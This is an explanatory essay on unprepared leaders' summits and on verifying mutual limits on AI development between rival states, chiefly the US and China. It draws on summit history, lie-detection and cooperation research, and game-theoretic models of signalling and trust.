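# Unstructured leaders' summits and verifiable restraint in AI development between rival states

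## What an unstructured summit is and what verifiable restraint means

A summit is a meeting of heads of state or government. Most summits are prepared, meaning that officials spend months negotiating a text beforehand and the leaders come to settle its last disputed points or to sign it. At an unstructured summit, the leaders meet without a substantive text that their officials have already negotiated, though they may still bring briefing papers, proposals and a large staff.

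Leaders of rival states have used both kinds of meeting to bargain over weapons, and since 2023 the American and Chinese presidents have also used their meetings to discuss the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). Limits between the two countries could cover AI in weapons and command systems, or frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A government that restrains its own programme takes a risk if its rival does not, and the rival's promise offers little protection. Verifiable restraint is therefore important. It means a limit on developing or using AI where the other side can check compliance well enough to act on the result.

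### How officials prepare a summit

The G7, the annual meeting of the leaders of seven large industrial democracies, has a well-documented routine. Each leader appoints a personal representative, known as a sherpa. John Kirton's *The Significance of the Seven-Power Summit* describes the sherpas' calendar as it stood after the first fifteen years of meetings. They first met in the autumn before the summit to compare what their leaders wanted and what they could accept given their domestic politics. In early winter they discussed the agenda. About two months later they discussed what the communiqué, the leaders' joint statement, might contain, and in the last month they worked on the wording of a "thematic paper" that was in effect a draft communiqué. At the summit they worked through the final night and in the morning gave the leaders a nearly finished text, with the remaining disagreements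 in square brackets.

Multilateral negotiators commonly put square brackets around a word, a paragraph or a whole document to show that at least one party objects to it, as Allan and Chasek explain in *Texts*, a chapter on how to read negotiating documents. Their example is Article 2 of the Paris Agreement on climate change. When the draft reached the last round of talks, it still had six bracketed versions of the temperature goal, including "below 2 °C", "below 1.5 °C" and "as far below 2 °C as possible". The parties also disputed the verbs. In a treaty, "shall" creates the strongest legal obligation and "should" only an expectation, while a phrase such as "as appropriate" lets a government avoid the commitment later.

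This work shows the leaders which sentences everyone accepts and which few words they still have to negotiate. The Fiscal Times reported that at the 2017 summit of the G20, a wider group of large economies, aides to the host, Chancellor Angela Merkel, and to her guests worked until two in the morning. According to the report, they left the leaders one unresolved passage, on an American demand for a reference to fossil fuels. Leaders who meet without a draft can discover that they agree on more than their officials thought possible, but they can also leave without noticing that they meant different things by the same word.

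Preparation usually produces an agreed statement, but the statement does not bind anybody. Koch (2017), in *Have the G7 or G8 Leaders Ever Agreed Not to Issue a Communiqué?*, knew of no year in which the leaders' representatives prepared a declaration and the leaders then failed to agree on one. In 2018, however, President Donald Trump withdrew American support from a G7 document he had just accepted. Bloomberg's *G-20 Is Working on an Endangered Species* (2018) treats this as one of two collapses of the communiqué process that year. Allan and Chasek note that drafts have no legal standing, and that under the procedural rules of most environmental treaties, the parties lose whatever progress a draft contained if they fail to adopt it.

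### Five features that vary separately

A summit is unstructured when it has no draft. How unstructured it is also depends on four other features, and a meeting can show some of them more strongly than others.

| Feature | Question to ask of a meeting | Most prepared | Least prepared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda | Have both sides agreed what the leaders will discuss? | A list of subjects, settled in advance | Either leader may raise anything |
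| Draft text | Do the leaders have a joint text with its disputes marked? | A few words left in brackets | No joint text; at most each side's own paper |
| Expert preparation | Have specialists worked out what the proposals would require? | Months of technical meetings | Leaders rely on memory and short briefings |
| Advisers in the room | Who can correct a leader while he is talking? | Ministers and specialists at the table | Leaders and interpreters only |
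| Mandate for follow-up | Have the leaders ordered someone to finish the work? | Named officials, a task and a deadline | A promise to stay in touch |

The G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025 was clearly prepared. *G20 sherpas reach agreement on a Leaders’ Declaration ahead of Johannesburg Summit* (Fabricius, 2025) reports that the sherpas finished the declaration on a Friday morning after more than five days of talks. GDN Online quoted the host's spokesman as saying that after a year's work the text "can't be renegotiated". In contrast, the Reykjavik summit in October 1986 was clearly unprepared. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev began talks without a joint draft, eleven days after their governments had announced the meeting.

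Many meetings fall between the two. From 2002 to 2006 the host of the G8 (the G7 with Russia) issued a summary of the leaders' discussion instead of a negotiated communiqué, as Koch records, although the sherpas still prepared the summits on their usual calendar. Leaders can also do the opposite and set aside a competent text to talk alone. A missing draft is easier to remedy than a missing specialist. Leaders can order officials to write a text afterwards, but if one of them accepts a proposal he has misunderstood and no specialist is there to correct him, the mistake is harder to repair.

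A summit can be informal, secret or brief without being unprepared, although journalists and diplomats often use the four words interchangeably. Informality describes how leaders behave, and leaders on first-name terms may be working from a text that took a year to write. Secrecy concerns who knows about a negotiation, and the preparation itself can be secret. In 1993 Israeli and Palestinian negotiators secretly completed a declaration in Norway before Yitzhak Rabin and Yasser Arafat attended its public signing in Washington. A brief meeting can also follow preparation. Trump and President Xi Jinping talked for about an hour in Shenzhen in November 2026, but trade officials from both countries had met by video six days earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The video meeting is evidence of preparation on trade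 but doesn't show that anyone had drafted anything on AI, so the five features have to be judged separately for each subject at a meeting.

After a summit, each government publishes a readout, its own account of the conversation, which the other side has not agreed to. Kirton found a "frenzy of competitive briefings" even at G7 summits, where each delegation promoted the version most favourable to itself, but the carefully drafted communiqué served as a common reference afterwards. An unstructured summit produces no joint text, so the readouts may be the only record. If they differ, neither government has broken its word, because the two never agreed on a text.

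### The four parts of verifiable restraint

A limit that a rival can check has four parts: the thing limited, an observable sign that a state is keeping or breaking the limit, a means of checking for that sign, and a response to a breach. The American and Chinese governments have not agreed to any such limit on AI, so any example is hypothetical.

Suppose two states agree not to train any AI model with more than 10²⁶ operations. This ceiling limits compute, the processing power that developers use to train or run AI. Engineers measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, or in chips multiplied by time, and they can convert between the two. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second performs about 3.5 × 10²¹ in 100 days, so a developer would need about 30,000 such chips working together for 100 days to reach the ceiling.

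The limited activity is then a training run above 10²⁶ operations. Outsiders can't see the operations themselves, but the observable sign could be the building, cooling plant and tens of megawatts of electricity that 30,000 chips need. The means of checking might be inspectors, records from the chips, or national technical means, the treaty term for a state's own satellites, sensors and intelligence, which it can use without the other side's help. The response to a breach might begin with a demand for an explanation and end with releasing the injured state from the ceiling. Without an agreed response, a state that discovers a breach has no settled way to pursue it.

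Even this simple example leaves gaps. A developer could divide one large run among several smaller sites. A busy data centre may be training a forbidden model or serving millions of customers with a permitted one, and the electricity meter reads the same in both cases. Better software may later allow developers to train an equally able model with a tenth of the compute, and then the ceiling would no longer limit what the parties cared about. Someone has to write definitions that close these gaps, or decide which ones the two sides can accept.

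A state can check compliance "well enough to act on" if it would probably discover a breach large enough to matter while it still had time to respond. The time available depends on what is being limited. Secretly built missiles may take years to alter the balance of forces, but once a state has finished training a forbidden model, it can copy it in hours.

### Pledges, incident channels and limits

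Most of what leaders have said to each other about AI does not include all four of these parts. In November 2024 President Joe Biden and President Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). According to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before. Dawn reported that the official Chinese summary included the same point, so on this occasion the readouts matched.

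The Lima statement is a pledge, meaning a stated commitment with no agreed means of checking it. It identifies what to limit, but only loosely. An officer who has two minutes to approve a computer's recommendation is in some sense in control, but the two presidents did not publicly settle whether that would satisfy the pledge. An outsider would have trouble finding any sign of compliance, because the evidence lies inside nuclear command procedures, which are among the secrets states guard most closely.

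In game theory, cheap talk is a statement whose speaker loses nothing if it is false. Pledges are often cheap talk, but a leader who has staked his reputation on a promise may face consequences at home for breaking it. A costly signal is an act that a state with hostile intentions would lose too much by imitating. Expense alone is not enough, since a hostile state can afford a military parade as easily as a peaceful state can. Admitting a rival's inspectors to a data centre could be a costly signal, because a state hiding a forbidden training run there would risk losing it.

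An incident channel is an agreed line for telling the other government about serious AI events. The American and Chinese governments announced that they would set one up in September 2026, after a summit in Washington (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), refers to "SI incidents" because the Trump administration prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

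An older arrangement shows what such a line is for. In a 2013 joint statement, which the American Presidency Project reproduces, the American and Russian presidents opened their Nuclear Risk Reduction Center links, in service since 1987, to questions about cyber incidents. If one country suffered an attack that seemed to come from the other, its officials could make a formal inquiry at any hour before anyone drew a conclusion and retaliated. That may be very valuable in a crisis, but it doesn't limit what either government can build or use, and neither has to answer truthfully.

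### Limits on use and limits on development

A limit on military use governs what commanders may let an AI system do, whereas a limit on development governs which systems anyone may build. Scott Bessent, the American Treasury Secretary, relied on this difference when he described the Shenzhen understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. He said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead (Reuters, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Two states can race to build the better system while agreeing that it will never order a strike by itself.

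Limits on use are probably easier for leaders to accept than limits on development, since neither side would fall behind in AI by agreeing to them, but they are harder to check. Whether a human approved a strike depends on software and procedure inside a headquarters, and a government could change either one overnight. A large training run is easier to check because it occupies land and draws power for weeks. But a limit on development affects commercial products, scientific research and national rank, and a general-purpose model has no separate military version that negotiators could ban on its own.

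Leaders can settle some of the four parts alone, but others need experts and a written text. Two leaders can name a thing to limit in one sentence, and only they can decide to admit foreign inspectors or to abandon an agreement after a breach. They are much less likely to know whether a given electricity meter reading distinguishes a forbidden training run from ordinary business. It is less obvious who has to define the thing limited, because a choice that sounds political also raises technical questions, such as whether two runs of half the size count as one.

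## Whether leaders can judge each other's intentions in person

Two leaders who meet without a draft agreement may come home with nothing in writing, but each will have formed an opinion of the other, which defenders of unstructured summits consider valuable. They argue that a president who has spent hours with a rival learns whether the rival means what he says, and can then accept risks he would refuse if he had only letters and intelligence reports.

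The claim that leaders can judge each other's intentions in person depends on four premises. A leader must give off cues, in his face, voice or manner, that he doesn't fully control. Those cues must differ according to whether he intends to cooperate or cheat. The other leader must read them correctly, usually through an interpreter. And the intention he reads must be that of the whole state and last as long as the agreement does. A president could be an excellent judge of character and still misjudge a rival state because its leader was sincere but his generals were not, or because that leader was about to lose office.

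The British International Studies Association defines trust as the expectation of no harm in a situation where harm is always possible. Leaders can hold that expectation firmly on poor evidence, so two leaders' trust in each other does not show that it is justified.

### Signals, indices and personal impressions

Scholars of international relations long doubted that leaders could learn much about each other's intentions by meeting, because a leader who plans to cheat has good reason to appear friendly. The political scientist Robert Jervis introduced the standard terms for this problem in 1970. The profile *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics* explains that he distinguished signals, which an actor can send easily, from indices, which are either too hard to fake or inherent in the actor. A promise not to invade is a signal, while an army with no fuel or bridging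 equipment near the border is an index, because an invader would need both.

A leader's manner could belong to either class. A tremor in his voice is an index if he can't suppress it. But once he knows others are watching for it, he has a reason to learn to suppress it, and national leaders have usually had decades of practice.

Leaders don't seem to share the scholars' doubts. *The Personal Touch*, by Hall and Yarhi-Milo, argues that leaders treat their own impressions of another leader as credible evidence of sincerity, in addition to costly signals. Yarhi-Milo's related selective attention thesis predicts that a state's political leaders and its intelligence services will disagree about the same adversary because they attend to different indicators. For example, a president may draw on a vivid memory of a conversation while his analysts draw on missile counts. Neither argument shows that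 leaders' impressions are accurate. If anything, the arguments make accuracy more important, because a president who trusts his own impression may overrule his analysts.

Holmes (2013) offered a biological reason to think leaders' impressions of each other might be accurate in *The Force of Face-to-Face Diplomacy*. In the early 1990s, researchers in Parma found neurons in macaque monkeys that fire both when the monkey grasps an object and when it watches someone else grasp one. Holmes argued that a similar mirroring system in humans lets people who meet in person simulate each other's states of mind, which gives them some access to intentions that most theories of international relations treat as hidden.

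Neuroscientists dispute how much mirror neurons explain. Gregory Hickok, a leading critic, pointed out in 2009 that patients who can no longer perform an action because of brain damage can often still recognise it, which they shouldn't be able to do if recognition depended on their own motor system. The intentions studied in these experiments are also very different from the ones that matter at a summit. An observer may be able to tell from a hand's movement that it is about to lift a cup, but there is no such movement to watch when judging whether a government will keep to a ceiling on training runs two years from now.

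Holmes (2018) bases the case for meeting in person on social neuroscience and psychology broadly, not on one type of neuron, and argues that a meeting can reassure a leader or let him detect offensive intentions. This claim is stronger and easier to test than the usual one that meetings build rapport. If meetings give leaders information about each other's intentions, some leaders should come home more alarmed than they were before.

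### How well people detect lies

Psychologists have often measured how well people detect lies. In 2006 Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled the results of 206 documents covering 24,483 judges. In a typical experiment, some speakers told the truth and others lied, and the judges decided which were which in real time, without training or equipment. The judges were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They accepted 61% of the true statements but caught 47% of the lies, since they tended to believe what they heard.

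The same work also found that people tended to regard a conversation partner as honest, and that speakers with a strong motive to be believed looked more deceptive, even when they were telling the truth. In a second analysis two years later, Bond and DePaulo found that judges differed little in skill, but speakers differed greatly in how honest they appeared. A leader with an open, easy manner would therefore gain trust whatever he intended, and a stiff one would lose it even if he were sincere. This counts against the premise that cues reflect intentions, however skilled the observer is at reading them.

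Summits differ from laboratory experiments, as their defenders can fairly object. The leaders have hours together, they have read files on each other, and the stakes are enormous. Some of this probably helps, but mostly because it gives a leader things to check. In 2002, Hee Sun Park, Timothy Levine and their colleagues asked people how they had found out about real lies. Few described noticing something in the liar's behaviour at the time. They had usually heard from a third party, found physical evidence or received a confession later. Experience does not obviously make people better at detecting lies, since Bond and DePaulo found police officers and other professionals no more accurate than anyone else.

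### What conversation does to cooperation

The experimental evidence supports summits much more strongly on another point, since it shows that talking makes people more likely to cooperate even when nothing binds them to what they have said.

Experimenters study this question with social dilemmas, games in which each player earns more by acting selfishly whatever the others do, but all would earn more if everyone cooperated. David Sally reviewed more than 100 such experiments in 1995 and found that discussion raised the rate of cooperation by roughly 40 percentage points. Daniel Balliet's 2010 review put the average effect of communication at about one standard deviation, which is large for psychology. Face-to-face discussion had an effect of about 1.2 standard deviations, and written messages only about 0.5. If talk in these games were as empty as theory suggests, all these effects should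 be close to zero.

These results support the argument that conversation can change people's intentions, rather than that people can read them. Some players may have decided while talking to cooperate, because they had made a promise or begun to think of the group as theirs, so the players did not necessarily discover which of their partners were already honest. A summit could likewise change what two leaders want, and a leader's mistaken first impression of the other might become accurate during the meeting.

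Most of the subjects in both kinds of experiment were students, and how well they represent heads of government depends on the question. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon ran a survey experiment on members of the Israeli Knesset as well as the public, and found that costly signals shaped the judgements of both groups. This is some evidence that politicians do not reason about signals entirely differently from other people. But the subjects were judging a state's resolve, meaning whether it would carry out a threat, from a written scenario. The experiment did not test whether politicians can judge each other's intentions in person.

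The social dilemma experiments resemble a summit less than the lie-detection experiments do. Their players decide for themselves, for modest sums, usually within minutes of talking. A president decides after his ministers, legislature and armed forces have had weeks to argue with him, which may undo the effect of a good conversation. Sally's and Balliet's results are reasonable evidence of the direction of the effect on leaders, but not of its size.

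### How far an impression should change a decision

To see how useful an accuracy of 54% is, suppose two states are each deciding whether to restrain their AI programmes or race. The invented payoffs below are one state's, and the rival's are the same with the roles reversed.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This state restrains | 3 | −5 |
| This state races | 2 | 0 |

Mutual restraint is the best result for both states, so neither wants to cheat a partner it expects to cooperate. But a state does worst when it alone shows restraint. If the rival shows restraint with probability *p*, restraint has an expected payoff of 3*p* − 5(1 − *p*), or 8*p* − 5, and racing has an expected payoff of 2*p*. Restraint is at least as good as racing when 8*p* − 5 ≥ 2*p*, so *p* must be at least 5/6, or about 0.83.

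Suppose that before the summit the leader puts *p* at 0.60, and that he comes away with a favourable impression. If his impressions are 54% accurate, a rival who will restrain makes a good impression 54% of the time and a rival who will race makes one 46% of the time. Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

(0.60 × 0.54) ÷ (0.60 × 0.54 + 0.40 × 0.46) ≈ 0.64

The leader should still race. If he instead receives a favourable result from a monitoring system that is 90% accurate, the same calculation gives 0.54 ÷ 0.58, or about 0.93, and he should restrain. An unfavourable result would reduce his belief to about 0.14, whereas a bad impression would reduce it only to 0.56. His impressions would have to be about 77% accurate for one favourable impression to raise his belief above 0.83.

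The answer depends on the loss, *L*, that the state suffers if it restrains alone. With the other payoffs unchanged, restraint is worthwhile when *p* is at least *L* ÷ (1 + *L*). A leader who starts at 0.60 would restrain without any new evidence if *L* were 1.5 or less. A good impression would change his decision only if *L* were between 1.5 and about 1.76, while a good monitoring result would change it for any *L* between 1.5 and 13.5. So an impression can change a decision that was nearly even, but it makes hardly any difference when the risk is larger.

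Monitoring, unlike personal impressions, can also reduce the harm from a rival's cheating. A state that discovers cheating early enough to respond loses less by having restrained, so its leader needs less trust. With *L* at 1 instead of 5, the leader needs a belief of only 0.50, and his original 0.60 is enough.

The example leaves out that the rival is making the same calculation. A rival that wants mutual restraint will still race if it doubts the first state will hold back, so *p* has to account for both the rival's trust and its preferences. A leader at a summit must therefore convince the rival of their own intentions as well as judge the rival's.

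Kydd (2000) used a game-theoretic model to analyse how states can reassure each other through costly signals. His main result is that two trustworthy states can do so if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. In practice, one state makes a concession that leaves it somewhat exposed. To be informative, the concession must be large enough that a state planning to cheat later would not make it, but small enough that an honest state would. Where trust is very low, there may be no such concession. A meeting might help by raising confidence just enough for one side to take a modest first step, or by showing each leader which concession the other would find convincing, but the rival would still learn more from the concession than from the meeting.

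Disbelieving a rival can also prevent an agreement that both sides want. Larson (1997), in *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations*, defines a missed opportunity as a case in which the parties would have preferred at least one available agreement to no agreement. She asks whether the Cold War contained such cases, given what the arms race cost both sides. In the example, two states that want restraint but both stop at 0.60 will race and get 0 each, when they could have had 3 each.

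### From the leader to the state

Wong (2016) argues that diplomats who meet in person exchange expressions of their own intentions, "and by extension" those of their governments, that would be lost or distorted in more impersonal channels. Inferring a government's intentions from a diplomat's is a large step, and Nicholas Wheeler's book *Trusting Enemies* (2018) shows how often leaders fail to make it.

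Wheeler argues that a signal's costliness doesn't explain why it works, because the receiver decides whether it looks costly. He looks for the explanation in the relationship between the leaders. When they meet, each may come to see the other as a human being with a legitimate need for security, and may then understand their own interests differently. He calls the result bonding trust, in which the leaders stop calculating the risk of betrayal. He distinguishes it from calculative trust, in which they accept the risk because they think the odds are good.

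Wheeler's book has three cases. Reagan and Gorbachev bonded, and Wheeler credits their trust with helping to end the Cold War. Prime ministers Atal Bihari Vajpayee of India and Nawaz Sharif of Pakistan came to trust each other's intentions when they met in Lahore in February 1999. Within months Pakistani forces had crossed the line of control at Kargil, in Kashmir, and the two countries were fighting. Wheeler argues that Vajpayee had judged Sharif correctly, but that Pakistan's military leaders wrecked what the two men had begun. In the third case, President Barack Obama wrote to Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, but never met him, and no bond formed.

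In his introduction to *Roundtable XI-4* (Jervis, Stein and colleagues, 2019), a discussion of Wheeler's book, Jervis observes that every negotiator he has spoken to stressed personal relations, which academic theory mostly ignores. He also notes that only one of the three cases produced both bonded trust and an agreement, and that officials who were not at the meeting, and so never felt its effect, can block what follows. Janice Gross Stein's review is harsher. She lists the conditions Wheeler's theory requires, from sensitivity to the other side's fears to a change in the leaders' sense of who they are, and warns that the theory may be "elegant but largely irrelevant".

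Stein's counterexample is the peace between Egypt and Israel. President Anwar Sadat flew to Israel in 1977, and most of Israel's senior leaders correctly concluded that he wanted peace. Yet he and Prime Minister Menachem Begin disliked each other intensely. *Summit Meetings* (Druckman and Wallensteen, 2017) recounts that their direct meetings at Camp David the following year made the dislike worse, and President Jimmy Carter had to deal with them separately. They still reached an agreement after long, hard bargaining, and it has lasted for decades. Sadat's journey convinced the Israelis largely because it was so dangerous for him, at home and in the Arab world. It worked as a costly signal, which he would have sent even if the Israelis had been unable to judge his sincerity in person.

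States can also trust each other without much help from individuals. In *The Dark Matter of World Politics*, Ku and Mitzen (2022) argue that scholars who study trust between leaders assume, without saying so, a general confidence in the international order and in states as persons that can act and keep their word. If they are right, a leader's assurance is credible partly because the listener already believes that a lasting state stands behind it. Where that belief is weak, a warm meeting does less to create trust. Trust in states is also the only kind that could outlast the leaders, and Kennedy and Khrushchev had both left office within three and a half years of their only summit.

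### What the counts of summits show

Case studies can't show how often summits improve relations, because scholars tend to choose memorable summits. Statistical work is limited. In 1964 the sociologist Johan Galtung found that great-power leaders met less often when their blocs were most polarised. Thompson and Modelski listed 124 summits among the five major powers between 1948 and 1971, and found no link between how often summits took place and either military spending or the intensity of conflict.

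Druckman and Wallensteen compiled the fullest record for a pair of rivals, covering just over 100 meetings between American and Soviet or Russian leaders from 1943 to 2014. They compared the number of summits in each year with the number of armed conflicts either country fought in before, during and after that year. After the Cold War, years with more summits also had more armed conflict. For conflicts involving the United States, the correlations were 0.77 before the summits, 0.77 during them and 0.80 afterwards. For those involving Russia, they were 0.65, 0.70 and 0.68. They conclude that wars prompt summits and that summits do not reduce the wars.

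This evidence counts against the hope that meetings generally calm a rivalry, but it has little bearing on whether leaders read each other correctly. Druckman and Wallensteen say they had no systematic way to measure trust. They give equal weight to three days in Tehran in 1943 and about ten minutes in Brisbane in 2014, and four-fifths of the meetings took place after the Cold War, many of them on the margins of G8 or G20 gatherings. Most of the wars were with other countries. Such a count could not show that a summit had prevented a nuclear crisis.

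Leaders also choose when to meet. Fehrs (2024), in *The Cold War Tango*, explains the timing of Cold War summits by how secure the leaders were in office. If secure leaders are more likely to seek a summit and also better able to make concessions, relations may improve after a summit more because of that security than because of the meeting. Researchers would need to separate these two effects, and few have done anything similar. *Leader Similarity and International Sanctions* (2026) still describes statistical evidence that leaders matter in international politics as comparatively scarce.

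Summits may also affect public opinion. Plithides (2021), in *Why Summit Optics May Help De-escalate Public Appetite for Conflict*, found that joint photographs from the Singapore summit made American opinion less hostile towards North Korea. That could give a president more freedom to negotiate, but it does not help him judge his counterpart's intentions.

### Munich, Vienna and Geneva

Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, met Adolf Hitler three times in September 1938. The first meeting, at Berchtesgaden, was unstructured, with no joint text and only Hitler's interpreter present. Chamberlain wrote to his sister that, in spite of the hardness in Hitler's face, he seemed "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word". A week later, at Bad Godesberg, Hitler rejected terms that met his earlier demands and asked for more. In Munich at the end of the month, Britain, France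 and Italy agreed to let him take the Sudetenland, the largely German-speaking border region of Czechoslovakia. They worked from a draft that German officials had written and Mussolini presented as his own. Hitler's troops occupied Prague the following March.

Chamberlain misread Hitler himself. Hitler controlled German policy and his aims did not change, so a gap between the leader's intentions and the state's actions can't explain the failure. How much the misreading mattered is less clear, because Britain was not ready for war, most of the public wanted to avoid one, and Chamberlain had decided on a settlement before he flew to Germany. He may have believed Hitler because he needed to. That possibility does little to support the case for summits, since leaders who have staked a policy on a meeting will often need to believe the other side.

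When John F. Kennedy met Nikita Khrushchev in Vienna in June 1961, Khrushchev threatened to sign a separate peace treaty with East Germany by the end of the year, which would have endangered Western access to West Berlin. Kennedy told a journalist afterwards that he had taken a beating. In the usual account, which Druckman and Wallensteen repeat with some caution, the inexperienced president lost a test of will. Many writers add that Khrushchev judged Kennedy weak and acted on that judgement by sending missiles to Cuba in 1962.

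It is uncertain how much Khrushchev's impression of Kennedy in Vienna influenced his later decisions on Berlin and Cuba. He had other reasons to put missiles in Cuba, and East Germany was losing its workforce through Berlin whatever he thought of Kennedy. But what each man could have learned about the other in Vienna was misleading. Khrushchev did not carry out the threat he had made in person, and let his deadline on Berlin lapse that October. If he concluded that Kennedy would give way under pressure, the naval blockade of Cuba proved him wrong.

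The defenders' best example is the Geneva summit of November 1985. Reagan and Gorbachev talked privately, with only their interpreters present, and the summit ended without an arms agreement. According to BISA, Reagan later said that when he shook Gorbachev's hand and looked into his eyes, he knew they could make progress. He was right, and he recognised this earlier than many of his own officials. But one correct judgement can't show that the method is sound, because Chamberlain used the same method with just as much confidence and was wrong.

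Defenders reply that trust grows through repeated meetings, so no single meeting should matter so much. Holmes and Wheeler (2019), in *Social bonding in diplomacy*, ask why some pairs of leaders bond when others don't, and treat Reagan and Gorbachev's summits as a process. Forsberg (1999), in *Power, interests and trust*, likewise presents the end of the Cold War as a story of trust developing over time, and does not reduce that trust to a by-product of other changes.

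Repeated meetings would help if each impression were independent of the others. A leader who starts at 0.60 would then pass 0.83 after eight favourable impressions, even at 54% accuracy. But impressions of the same person are not independent. If Gorbachev had simply had an honest manner, he would have had it at every meeting, and Reagan would have made the same mistake each time.

A series of meetings can give each leader time to compare the other's promises with his conduct. Reagan and Gorbachev met five times in just over three years. During that time Gorbachev freed prominent dissidents, accepted American inspectors at Soviet missile sites under a 1987 treaty, began to withdraw from Afghanistan and announced a cut of half a million troops. Kydd uses his model to interpret this policy of reassurance. Such acts would have seriously harmed the plans of a Soviet leader who intended to attack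 the West. Chamberlain met Hitler three times within about two weeks. The one piece of conduct he could observe in that time, Hitler's new demands at Bad Godesberg, should have lowered his confidence.

In the Soviet case, the evidence from personal meetings is hard to separate from the evidence from major concessions, because each may have made the other possible. Reagan might have dismissed the early concessions as propaganda if he had never met Gorbachev, and Gorbachev might not have risked them with a president he thought was preparing for war. The order of events helps somewhat, because most of the major concessions came after the second summit, at Reykjavik in October 1986. The two men therefore had little more than their impressions to go on when they discussed the largest arms reductions either had ever proposed.

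## How concessions are made when no text has been prepared

Unlike Reagan and Gorbachev, most arms negotiators work from a joint draft, which affects what they concede as well as how they record it. Once a negotiator accepts a clause, the other side can cite it later, and he has to ask openly if he wants to take it back. Drafting also reveals disagreements sooner. Two governments can both favour "deep cuts in strategic arms" for years and discover that they disagree only when they have to list the weapons. Officials can also show a draft to people outside the room while there is still time to change the wording. A general may notice that a limit would leave a base exposed, or an ally may notice that it would abolish a missile he has ordered.

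Drafting also makes officials cautious. They concede only what their instructions allow, usually one clause at a time, because the next round will start from whatever they have given away. Leaders without a draft can go beyond those instructions because they issue them. They can also trade across subjects that separate delegations would normally handle.

Suppose that cuts in heavy missiles would benefit one state by 4 units and harm its rival by 2, while limits on missile defence would benefit the rival by 4 and harm the first state by 2. Neither state would concede on one subject alone, but each gains 2 if they settle both together. The package widens the bargaining range, the set of agreements that both sides prefer to no agreement. If the limits on missile defence would harm the first state by 5, however, it would reject the package, and the missile cuts would fail too.

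### When cheap talk carries information

Nothing binds a leader to an offer he makes in conversation, so most such offers are cheap talk. In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a listener can learn from such statements. In their model, the speaker knows something the listener doesn't, the listener makes a decision that affects them both, and the two want slightly different decisions.

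In a hypothetical case, a state wants its rival to hold back missile defences while both disarm. The state needs between 0 and 10 years of restraint, with every value equally likely, and only its leader knows the figure. The rival wants to grant exactly what the state needs, since too little would scare the state out of disarming and too much would delay the rival's programme for nothing. The leader wants one year more than the state needs. If the rival believed any figure he gave, he would add a year. The rival would expect that and discount the figure, so the leader would exaggerate further, and the rival could not rely on any exact number.

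A vaguer statement can still be credible. Suppose the leader says only whether he needs less or more than 3 years, and the rival grants the midpoint of that range, either 1.5 years or 6.5. A leader who needs exactly 3 years would like 4, which is 2.5 years from either answer, so he is indifferent. A leader who needs less does better with 1.5 years, and one who needs more does better with 6.5, so neither gains by lying. In general, the dividing line falls at 5 − 2*b* years, where *b* is the number of extra years the leader wants. When *b* is 1, no finer division is credible. Once *b* reaches 2.5, the line falls to zero and the rival learns nothing. Talk can therefore give a rival only rough information, and only when the two sides' interests are close.

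Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons applied the idea to bargaining in 1989. In their model, a buyer and a seller can each claim to be keen on a trade before they negotiate seriously. Sounding keen makes serious negotiation more likely but leads to a worse price. Suppose, with invented numbers, that sounding keen raises a leader's chance of serious talks from 50% to 90% but loses him 4 points on the terms. A leader who badly needs a deal values it at 10 on good terms and 6 on poor ones. He should sound keen, because 0.9 × 6 is 5.4, while 0.5 × 10 is 5. A leader who needs a deal less values it at 5 or 1. He should sound reluctant, because 0.5 × 5 is 2.5, while 0.9 × 1 is 0.9. The listener therefore learns which kind of leader he is facing, even though neither statement carries a penalty in itself.

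### Audiences and ratifiers at home

A statement is more credible when someone will punish the speaker for abandoning it. James Fearon called this penalty an audience cost in a 1994 article on international crises. A leader who threatens a rival in public and then backs down loses support at home, so the rival can take a public threat more seriously than a private one. In Michael Tomz's 2007 survey experiments, Americans disapproved more of a president who made a threat and backed down than of one who had stayed out of the dispute. In 2012, Marc Trachtenberg examined about a dozen great-power crises and found little sign that audience costs had mattered much in any of them.

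A leader who has promised voters that he will keep a weapons programme will find it hard to trade that programme away. In a private meeting, with no audience, he can make an offer more easily but also withdraw it more easily, which makes the offer less valuable to the rival.

Robert Putnam described the wider problem in 1988 as a two-level game, in which leaders bargain both with each other and with the legislators, generals and interest groups whose consent they need at home. He called the agreements that would pass at home a leader's win-set, and a deal has to lie in both leaders' win-sets. A narrow win-set makes failure more likely, but it can help a leader in bargaining, because he can say that his legislature would reject anything less. Leaders therefore have a reason to claim that their win-sets are narrower than they are.

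Putnam also distinguished voluntary defection, in which a government breaks a deal by choice, from involuntary defection, in which a leader wants to keep a deal but can't get it ratified. Preparation makes involuntary defection less likely, because officials consult people at home while they draft. An American president who improvises a treaty abroad still needs two-thirds of the Senate to approve it.

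### The opening offers at Reykjavik

Gorbachev proposed the Reykjavik meeting in a letter of 15 September 1986. *The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2006), a collection of planning papers from both capitals, shows that the two governments were preparing for different meetings. Secretary of State George Shultz advised Reagan on 2 October to expect groundwork for a later summit in the United States, and no agreement. At best, his department hoped to settle on a figure for ballistic missile warheads between the American proposal of 5,500 and the Soviet one of 6,400. Two days later Gorbachev told his staff to prepare a position with "breakthrough potential", with the final aim of abolishing nuclear weapons. The Soviet General Staff under Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev had already written an abolition programme, which Gorbachev had announced that January. The Soviet side therefore arrived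 with its own text, and the talks began with Soviet proposals.

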